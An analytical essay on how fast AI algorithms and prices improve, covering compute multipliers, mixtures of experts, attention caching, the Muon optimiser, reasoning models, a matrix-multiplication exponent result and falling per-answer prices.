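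Adoption is easier to observe and is decent evidence, because developers of large models risk a lot of money on their choices. But a 2% gain with no drawbacks will also spread quickly.

Some ideas matter because they make new tasks possible. A program that runs out of memory on long texts can't process them even with more time, so a compute multiplier is a poor measure of what a memory-saving method adds.

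The last test is novelty, which is roughly how the analyst of the NanoGPT speedrun sorted its records by depth. The Chinchilla correction had a large effect but was not very novel. It brought a several-fold gain that grew with scale, and it changed how developers train large models, but it only rebalanced model size and data. The Transformer passes all five tests, but it dates from 2017.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

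Developers see many ideas that they never publish, so their accounts are useful even without data. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls each improvement a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer get a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2 and some of about 2, and occasionally finds one of about 10. He guesses that together they improve efficiency about 4-fold a year.

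Very different mixtures of gains would give that rate. Eight 1.2-fold gains in a year multiply to 4.3-fold, two 2-fold gains multiply to 4-fold, and a single 10-fold gain every 20 months averages about 4-fold a year. The eight small gains would look like a steady trend, and the 10-fold gains like a series of jumps. Amodei doesn't say how often gains of each size occur, so his account is compatible with both.

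Amodei uses the 4-fold annual rate to argue that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that seemed surprisingly cheap, was no breakthrough. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay. At that rate, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less to train. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about as much as if it had been trained with half the compute, so a cost about 8 times lower than Sonnet's would have been on trend. The actual ratio was probably smaller. The argument is a useful check on claims of a jump, but it can't confirm the 4-fold rate because it assumes it. Amodei also runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

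Byrnes doesn't believe the four-fold annual rate, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over the seven years in which Amodei has worked mainly on Transformers. Even allowing for a slower start, Byrnes takes the claim to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain. The improvements to the core learning algorithm that he lists add up to less than 10-fold over that period, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He suspects that much of the remaining claimed gain is hardware progress counted twice.

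This could happen if a company's utilisation falls when it buys more chips and then recovers. It could also happen with shorter number formats. Suppose a new chip handles 8-bit numbers efficiently, and engineers work out how to train in 8 bits without harming the model, which cuts the cost 1.3-fold. The company may credit its engineers with a multiplier of 1.3, while an outside analyst counts the same saving as part of the chip's higher peak speed per dollar. Anyone who multiplies the two figures counts the saving twice and gets 1.69.

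The second kind of double counting depends on which hardware figure is used. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49-fold a year adjusts for number formats, so an analyst who uses it can count the 8-bit saving once, as software. A figure based on each chip's fastest format would already include that saving, so adding it as software would count it twice.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year may include better chips. He says that new chips have the same effect as new ideas, and just before making the guess he says that an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year left out "efficiency and hardware". If the guess includes chips, dividing it by 1.49 leaves about 2.7-fold a year for everything else, or roughly 1,000-fold over seven years. That is still far more than Byrnes accepts, but much less than 16,000-fold.

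One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not an average over seven years. Byrnes agreed that the wording said this, but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when more easy ideas were left. He added that if "once in a while" means three times, the 10-fold gains alone multiply to a 1,000-fold gain. The commenter answered that companies now have more researchers, and perhaps some help from AI.

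Another commenter had always assumed that the multipliers include better data, because companies use algorithms to select it. Gundlach wrote that latent attention, the Muon optimiser, methods for long texts and reinforcement learning are important, but that most of them came after the period his experiments cover.

The reply about timing seems right as a reading of Amodei, but it holds only if progress has sped up considerably, and the statistical evidence for that is weak. The replies about data and newer methods are more promising because some of those methods have been tested independently.

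### More experts, better balanced

Researchers had applied mixtures of experts to language models by 2017, but since 2022 they have taken the idea further. In each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3, every token uses 8 of 256 experts plus one that all tokens share, or 3.5% of the layer's experts. Kimi K2, a later model, has 384 experts and keeps the number of active parameters fixed.

The main difficulty is spreading tokens evenly across the experts. A small part of the model, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. If it sends one expert twice the average number of tokens, the chips that hold the others are idle half the time. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. Some systems also dropped tokens when an expert was full. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a small number to each expert's score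 and adjusts it during training, up when the expert gets too few tokens and down when it gets too many. This spreads the load without the usual penalty, so DeepSeek didn't have to drop tokens.

Byrnes first estimated the gain from mixtures of experts at 2-fold, then raised it to 3-fold after a commenter listed these refinements. Both numbers are rough guesses. The experimental estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold are higher, but they differ from each other and cover mixtures of experts as a whole, so they don't show how much the refinements added. If the gain grows with compute, mixtures of experts are probably the largest improvement in model design since 2022, although the basic idea is older.

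### Compressed attention memory

When a model writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache can become very large. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and heads of size 128 stores 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per token in every layer. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 67 GB. The model reads the whole cache for every new token, which takes about 34 milliseconds at the A100's top memory speed of 2 trillion bytes per second.

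In multi-query attention, from 2019, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, small groups of heads each share a set. In latent attention, the model stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it. The table gives the cache size for the same model if grouped-query attention uses 8 sets and the short list has 576 numbers.

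| Method | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 8,192 | 67 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | 2,048 | 17 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 4.7 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 2.1 GB |

Multi-query attention saves the most memory but makes the model worse. According to Byrnes, grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the key-value cache small. Amodei names the handling of this cache as one of DeepSeek-V3's two most innovative features.

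These methods hardly count as major when judged by compute-equivalent gain. Multi-query attention even made training less efficient in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. The methods are valuable for the uses they make practical, above all processing long texts for many users at once. They also work well with YaRN, which rescales how a model encodes positions so that it can handle longer texts after little extra training. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on texts of about 4,000 tokens, then used YaRN to raise the limit to 128,000 in 2,000 further training steps.

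### Sparse and linear attention

Sparse attention skips most of the attention scores. If a model divides a text of 2,048 tokens into blocks of 64 and lets each token attend only to tokens in its own block, it computes 64 scores per token instead of 2,048. But a token can then no longer draw directly on anything outside its block, which would be a serious defect in a language model.

Other uses tolerate it better. In a post on the PyTorch website, engineers describe a sparse kernel for models that rank advertisements, which often need to compare items only within small groups. Since each block of queries needs just one block of keys, the kernel can drop the running maximum, the rescaling and the stored row totals that FlashAttention uses. On a B200, the forward and backward passes together took 3.33 milliseconds, compared with 7.70 for FlashAttention-2 restricted to the same blocks. Utilisation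 in those layers rose by 30.6%.

This 2.3-fold speedup is a utilisation gain, because both kernels compute the same pattern. The baseline was also weak, since FlashAttention-2 predates the B200 and runs inefficiently on it. The engineers chose FlashAttention-2 because the newer block-sparse software, built on FlashAttention-4, needs blocks of at least 256 tokens.

Linear attention keeps information from the whole text but compresses it. It replaces the exponential in softmax with a simpler function, which lets the model keep a running total of the products of keys and values. For a head of size 128, this total is a table of about 128 × 128 numbers however long the text is, so the work per token stays constant instead of growing as it does with softmax. At 8,192 tokens, the multiplications fall by a factor of about 8,192 ÷ 128 = 64.

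A table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text, which is a milder form of the LSTM's problem. Neither this method nor sparse attention has been shown to clearly reduce the compute needed to train language models, and sparse attention did worse than ordinary attention in small experiments by Sanderson and colleagues.

### The Muon optimiser

Researchers have retested Muon more thoroughly than any other idea on the list. Muon, which appeared in 2024, is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. It treats each table of parameters as a whole, while the standard optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately.

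A table of changes is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength. In practice a few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest, so the model learns mostly along those. Muon makes all the strengths nearly equal. Computing the patterns exactly would be slow, so it applies a formula to the table five times, using only matrix multiplication and addition. The effect on a pattern of strength x is

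x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A pattern with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A pattern with strength 1, ten times as strong, goes to 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and finally 0.70, so the two end up almost equal.

Muon did well in early tests. *Muon* (2025), a study of models with latent attention and mixtures of experts, reports that the optimizer needed 48–52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, and that its advantage grew slightly with model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) recommends Muon as a direct replacement for AdamW in large-scale training.

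Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether such gains hold up in a fair comparison. They list ten newer optimisers, eight with a claimed speedup of 2-fold, one of 3-fold and one of 1.4-fold. Several of these claims used the same weak baseline, AdamW with a training recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimiser could appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

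Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and with up to eight times the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. The efficiency of the best ones, including Muon, fell from about 1.4 times that of AdamW on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest, whereas the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. If the decline continued up to frontier models, almost no gain would remain.

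The result isn't final, because the same research group may have found why the gain shrinks. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point to weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Weight decay controls how large a table of parameters becomes, and a change of a given size has less effect on a larger table. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each table and of each change to it. With Hyperball, Muon kept a 20–30% advantage over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training.

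They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, where Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. In the speedrun track that counts steps, Muon took 3,325 steps both with and without Hyperball, although the version with Hyperball ended at a very slightly lower loss. AdamW took 5,625 steps, so Muon appears 1.7 times as efficient there. That is a larger advantage than in the careful comparison for models of about the same size, probably because the AdamW entry had much less tuning.

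Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, directly measured how tuning affects a comparison between Muon and a variant that weakens weight decay as training goes on. With the same settings for both methods, the variant reduced compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each method separately, the factor was 1.03. The four repeated runs all favoured the variant, so the small gain seems real. The share of the apparent advantage that survived tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as the models grew, but the largest had only 15 million active parameters, and only the smallest size had repeated runs.

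Comparisons based on the amount of training data also leave out the time Muon takes to compute its updates. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. When actual training time was compared, AdamW won on both language models, because the optimiser took up more than half the time in a standard version of Muon. Wen and colleagues report that better code can reduce the extra time to under 10%. The optimiser also takes up a smaller share of the time when each step processes more text.

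The amount of text per step can even change the ranking. Another 2025 benchmark found that two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because that benchmark's main tests used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per step, while their own used at least 400,000.

Developers have adopted Muon anyway. Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K2 was trained with a variant. Developers may have private evidence of larger gains, but even a small gain would be reason enough to use it. A 1.1-fold gain saves 9% of the compute, or $9 million on a run that would otherwise cost $100 million. The independent tests put Muon near the bottom of Amodei's range, among the many multipliers of 1.1 to 1.4.

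### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers take less memory, and chips built for them can do about twice as many operations per second each time the length halves.

Most values in training are tiny, and a short format would round them to zero. The usual solution is to give each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor. One common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. If a block contains 0.002, 0.003, −0.001 and 0.004, multiplying by 1,500 gives 3, 4.5, −1.5 and 6, and only 4.5 needs rounding, to 4. Dividing by 1,500 then recovers three of the numbers exactly and changes 0.003 to about 0.0027.

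Suppose the last number is 0.4 instead. The scale must be 15 to fit it, so the others become 0.03, 0.045 and −0.015, which all round to zero. Because a single large value can make its neighbours round to zero, methods such as FlashAttention-3's random rotation are designed to spread large values out.

The speedup from shorter number formats has a low limit. If matrix multiplication takes 80% of the training time, doubling its speed makes training 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.67 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes training 2.5 times as fast. The operation count doesn't change, so the compute-equivalent gain is at most 1, and less if rounding harms the model. Making short formats reliable is hard and valuable, but each halving of the number length can speed up training only once, and only on chips that support it.

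### Reasoning models

The strongest candidate for a jump since 2022 is the reasoning model. Developers make one by using reinforcement learning to train a model that already predicts text well on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its steps before it answers, and the training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

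Amodei separates this training from his multipliers, which make an existing kind of training cheaper. This was a new kind of training, on which companies had so far spent very little. At that stage, he wrote, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Several companies could therefore catch up quickly, and DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 within months.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in August 2025 that the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times more training compute on benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition problems). Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

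How reasoning models compare with the Transformer depends on which estimate of the Transformer's contribution one uses. The 2024 statistical study put it at 7.2-fold, slightly less than Ho and Berg's 10-fold figure for reasoning models, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Ho and Berg's figure also comes from subjects with clear right answers, which suit the training of reasoning models especially well, so it is weak evidence about other qualities, such as how well a model writes prose.

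The Epoch Capabilities Index provides broader evidence by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Over the 26 months to November 2026, those rates amount to gains of about 30 and 13 points.

The index has kept growing faster for two years, whereas a one-time improvement would have raised it once and then left it growing at the old rate. This looks like a new source of progress that developers have been scaling up, so part of the extra growth comes from more compute and better practice problems rather than the original idea. The 6-point rate probably understates what other models could have achieved, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning.

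The gains from reinforcement learning and from its practice problems are also hard to separate. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that the problems would be useless without the training method, so it makes little sense to ask whether data or algorithms contributed more. The benefit of improving the method may depend on scale too. Ho cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve instead of just shifting it.

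The new post-training methods let OpenAI improve its best model while using less compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI didn't expect this to happen again with GPT-6. In its safety policy, Anthropic assumes that post-training improves efficiency 3-fold a year, but it calls the figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

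All these gains concern training, but reasoning makes a model use more computation per answer. Suppose an ordinary model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, and a reasoning model of the same size matches it with 10²⁴, which saves 9 × 10²⁴. Each has 100 billion active parameters, so it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the ordinary model answers in 500 tokens and the reasoning model in 10,000, each reasoning answer takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵ more operations. These extra operations would exceed the saving in training after about 4.7 billion answers, which a service giving a billion answers a day would reach within five days.

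The comparison is somewhat unfair to reasoning models, because users can reserve them for hard questions and because they can solve problems that no ordinary model of the time could. Judged by the new problems these models can solve, the idea is clearly major, but "10 times more efficient" describes only the compute used in training.

### FlashAttention by the same tests

| Idea | Gain in training compute | Grows with compute? | New since 2022? | What it made possible |
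|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined mixtures of experts | 2–3× by rough guess, perhaps more | Probably | Partly | Very large models at moderate cost |
| Grouped-query and latent attention | None shown | Unclear | Mostly | Long texts for many users |
| Muon | 1.1–1.4× | Disputed | Yes | Little |
| 8-bit and 4-bit training | None, but faster | No | Partly | Little |
| Reasoning models | About 10× on some benchmarks | Probably | Mostly | Much harder problems |
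| FlashAttention | None, but faster | No | Partly | Training on long texts |

FlashAttention does poorly on the tests behind growth statistics. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1, and the time it saves grows with the length of the text, not with training compute itself. Its result on novelty is mixed because most of its techniques were already known.

FlashAttention does very well on adoption and on making new things possible. By 2024 it was part of the usual baseline for speed competitions, and version 1 removed the memory limit that had kept most Transformers to short texts. It would rank near the top of a list of the software that large models depend on, but would not appear on a list of major ideas ranked by training operations saved.

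### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A mathematical result from November 2026 is almost the opposite case. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the operations in training, and the textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true minimum to be 2.

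OpenAI has now proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, and has formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4 in October, and an AI-generated proof that no method can do better in November. The November paper also states that, for every n of at least 2, multiplying two n × n tables takes at least n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The Lean proof doesn't cover this bound. At n = 8,192, the bound is about 320 million, compared with 550 billion multiplications for the textbook method.

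Maier says that the result "would not change practical computing", although the gap looks like an enormous opportunity. An exponent describes how the work grows for extremely large tables, and it ignores constant factors that can outweigh the saving at any size a computer will handle. OpenAI's October proof also didn't spell out a procedure, because it used non-constructive arguments. Pass (2026) notes this in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* and gives an explicit construction. Shpilka (2026) gives another in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

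Strassen's much simpler method shows the practical obstacles. One round of it removes an eighth of the multiplications but increases the number of block additions from 4 to 18. A GPU's tensor cores do multiplications quickly, while the extra additions run on slower units and can add memory traffic.

Saha and Ye's lower bound on attention's memory traffic is a further obstacle, because it holds however the program multiplies matrices. At the usual head sizes, a program that computes all the attention scores would have to move about as much data as FlashAttention does, even if it used a practical matrix multiplication algorithm with exponent 9/4.

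## Falling prices for a fixed level of performance

The price of getting a given score from an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than most estimates of progress in training. Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish them. But prices depend on chips, profit margins and model sizes as well as algorithms.

### What a price contains

Companies usually charge by the token. Ignoring the smaller charge for reading the question, the price of an answer is

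price = tokens per answer × operations per token × markup ÷ (peak operations per dollar × utilisation)

This is the cost identity for training, applied to running a model, with the seller's markup added. The number of operations per token depends mainly on the model's size, at about two per active parameter. The markup is the price divided by the cost of computing, so a seller with a markup below 1 loses money on each answer.

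The table shows an invented example in which all five terms improve.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2× |
| Operations per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5× |
| Peak operations per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5× |
| Utilisation | 10% | 20% | 2× |
| Markup | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33× |
| Price | 2 cents | 0.05 cents | 40× |

Customers see only the 40-fold total. Better kernels could explain the gain in utilisation, but the largest gain comes from using a smaller model, which may or may not involve a better algorithm. For example, a developer can train a small model for longer, which raises the one-time cost of training but makes every later answer cheaper.

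### Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The data cover about three years, but coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

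Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical. (Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but Epoch AI elsewhere dates o3 to April 2025, so they probably mean the smaller o3-mini.)

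Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest when a level of performance was new, starting at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) and slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. If the slowdown is steady, a new level of performance becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and another 9 times cheaper in its second.

The 13-fold figure is therefore an average over performance levels reached recently and those reached earlier, and the price of any one level doesn't fall at a constant rate. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early price drop comes from a shrinking markup. One commenter on their article adds that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so some prices may be below cost. This would affect the measured trend only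 if the size of the subsidy has changed since 2021, which it could well have.

### Dividing out margins and hardware

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove margins and hardware from the total. They collected the cheapest sellers' archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per question. They then fitted a formula relating the price of running the benchmark to the model's score and the date.

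The estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, prices fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32. The other two benchmarks had enough data for the full calculation.

| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
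|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, with hardware divided out | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the first two rows to shrinking margins at companies that keep their models private. To account for cheaper hardware, they assume that the price of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year and multiply each figure by 0.7. They call the result, about 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress.

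The hardware step makes little difference to the conclusion. Dividing by 1.49, Epoch AI's more recent figure for chips, gives 3.1 on both benchmarks.

The margin step is less convincing. It implies that shrinking margins cut prices 1.15-fold a year on the science test and 2.5-fold on the mathematics test. But a company charges the same price per token whichever test a customer runs, so one would expect similar factors. The private models may have improved faster at mathematics, or the difference may be noise, since the 90% intervals for the final figures run from about 1.4 to 8.

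The remaining 3-fold may still combine several kinds of improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues say that their broad definition of algorithmic progress could include better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts. Their method also doesn't remove the effect of higher utilisation, because better serving software lowers the price without changing the model. For support, they cite a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, excluding hardware improvements. If that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year.

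Progress also looks uneven within the science test, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. Prices fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models, but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. For scores between 40% and 60%, the price of private models dropped suddenly while open-weight prices did not, which the researchers take as a sign of competition.

### Cheapest models and typical models

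The choice of models affects the result more than the hardware correction does. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues included open-weight models that were not on the frontier, the hardware-adjusted gain fell to 1.9-fold a year on mathematics and 0.85-fold on science. The second figure means that prices fell more slowly than chips improved. The researchers argue that developers build many models for other purposes, such as fast responses, and that a customer who cares about cost will pick from the frontier. That is a good reason to use the frontier to describe what buyers can get, but it probably overstates technical progress because it selects models that happen to suit the benchmark or that someone is selling unusually cheaply.

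*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a broader survey of the market, also finds a slower fall: about 2.1-fold a year in price per token, after adjusting for quality. It combines 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models with 4,605 benchmark scores. When the same models are followed from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fall only about 10% a year. This method misses most of the saving, which comes from new models replacing old ones.

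However, the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. This seems to contradict Roodman and Bye, who also count the full cost of an answer. The results differ probably because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, where many customers buy more reasoning than they used to.

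Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data shifted the yearly price change by a factor of 1.6, but left the ranking of models almost unchanged. An index can therefore rank models reliably and still give a poor estimate of how fast they are getting cheaper.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Holding the price fixed cuts the measured rate of improvement on the science test by about half, so much of the progress on that test came with higher spending per answer. This was less true of mathematics and programming.

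### The 9-fold remainder

The simplest way to separate algorithms from chips in Epoch AI's figure is to divide by the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar:

13 ÷ 1.49 = 8.7

The figure of about 9-fold a year removes only hardware, one of the five terms in the price, so it does not isolate algorithmic improvement. It still includes changes in markup, model size, answer length and utilisation, along with any error in the chip figure. On the same basis, with private models included and only hardware divided out, *The Price of Progress* gives 3.7-fold on science and 8.2-fold on mathematics. Restricting the sample to open-weight models lowers both to about 3-fold.

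The 9-fold figure also doesn't confirm the yearly estimates for training, because a method can make answers cheaper without making training cheaper. Distillation is the clearest example.

### Distillation as the main cause

Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of the 3-fold yearly gain reported in *The Price of Progress*. Each time developers train a better large model, they can use its outputs to train better small ones. The small models then reach scores that used to require a bigger and more expensive model.

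A commenter objected that distillation should produce only a one-time gain, arguing that small models improved suddenly when developers began to distil them but have since only kept pace with large ones. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example. Alice distils one version of a large model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob later distils a much better version into one with 40 billion. Bob's model loses more in distillation but starts from a better teacher, so the two could get the same scores. The price would then fall 2.5-fold even though the distillation method had not changed.

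The reply seems right, because measuring a price trend means comparing small models with earlier large models, and the commenter was comparing them with large models of the same date. The commenter largely accepted this point but added that some gains from distillation might still count as algorithmic, such as when the small model learns from worked-out reasoning.

Two observations fit Byrnes's explanation. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, which is expected if small models learn from large ones. Prices also fall fastest at high levels of performance, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. Neither is decisive, because any improvement that helps models of all sizes would also keep small models close behind.

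Mixtures of experts are a competing explanation, since they also reduce the operations per token. Among the open-weight models in *The Price of Progress*, they make up much of the frontier at moderate and high prices, while ordinary dense models stop improving at about 60% on the science test. But the mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer, and some may themselves be distilled. A better test would be to train small models of one size with the same method, changing only the teacher, and measure how much each new teacher improves performance.

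If Byrnes is right, this part of the price decline depends on large models continuing to improve. It would soon end if they stopped improving, although better distillation methods could extend it.

### Memory and links between chips

Peak operations per dollar also understates how much hardware has helped, because it leaves out memory speed. To generate one token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 10 billion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 20 GB, which the A100 version with the fastest memory reads in 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the token takes only 0.06 milliseconds at peak throughput, so the arithmetic units of a chip serving one user would be idle more than 99% of the time.

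Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this example, about 150 users would keep the arithmetic units busy. But each user's text needs its own key-value cache, and long texts can fill the memory well before the chip reaches 150 users. Large models also have to be spread over several chips, which exchange data for every token. According to Epoch AI's model of serving costs, delays in the network between chips are a critical limit on speed. In the same model, the top speed for an ordinary Transformer grows only with the cube root of memory speed, so memory would have to be eight times as fast to double the top speed.

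A chip with faster memory or better links can produce more tokens even if its peak throughput stays the same. In the price formula, this gain appears as higher utilisation. Dividing by peak operations per dollar doesn't remove it, so it stays in the remainder and looks like better software.

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to correct for this. The index compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by operations per second. Li compared the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run agents, which is based on the index, with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. The number of chips affects both totals, so the ratio of the two growth figures is more informative. It implies that each unit of computing capacity became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents each year.

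If performance per dollar rose by the same additional factor, hardware would account for about a 2.7-fold fall a year (1.49 × 1.8), and the part of the 13-fold fall that hardware doesn't explain would shrink from about 9-fold to about 5-fold. This correction is rough because the factor of 1.8 covers a single year and agents use much longer texts than most benchmark questions do. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the balance between arithmetic and memory varies widely even among agent tasks, so no single index can suit them all.

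Hardware makers report much larger gains. Nvidia says its GB300 systems can run coding agents at as little as one-tenth the cost per token of its older H200 systems, although the peak 16-bit speed per chip is only about 2.3 times as high. Nvidia chose this best case, and such comparisons depend heavily on how fast each user wants the answer. Still, it shows that the cost of serving a model can fall by much more than a chip's advertised speed rises.

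### Serving software on a fixed chip

The cleanest way to measure the effect of kernels on prices is to change only the software and keep the chip and model fixed. Any gain in tokens per second then comes from the software rather than from distillation, new hardware or profit margins.

This requires a realistic workload, because different tasks strain different parts of the system. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a public test that replays recorded coding sessions that users agreed to share. The test removes the text but keeps the lengths, the timing and the amount of repeated material. The firm's partners have used it to make more than 50 improvements to serving programs, which suggests that software for agents was still far from fully optimized.

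Much of that work concerns reusing the key-value cache. An agent sends its whole history with each new step, so the system saves time if it keeps the cache from the previous step. With a history of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 new ones, it then processes only the 1,000 new tokens instead of all 101,000. But the cache may be on another chip, or may no longer fit in fast memory. SemiAnalysis therefore stresses sending each conversation to the chips that already hold its cache, and moving caches efficiently between kinds of memory. These changes reduce the number of operations and raise utilisation without changing the model.

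Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes little longer than writing one token. Epoch AI's model of serving costs suggests that this can double the speed of large models without raising costs or making the answers worse.

A twofold gain in speed at the same hardware cost is small compared with the total fall in prices. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they fall about 2,200-fold in three years. On a logarithmic scale, the twofold gain would explain 9% of that fall, and a tenfold rise in utilisation would explain only 30%.
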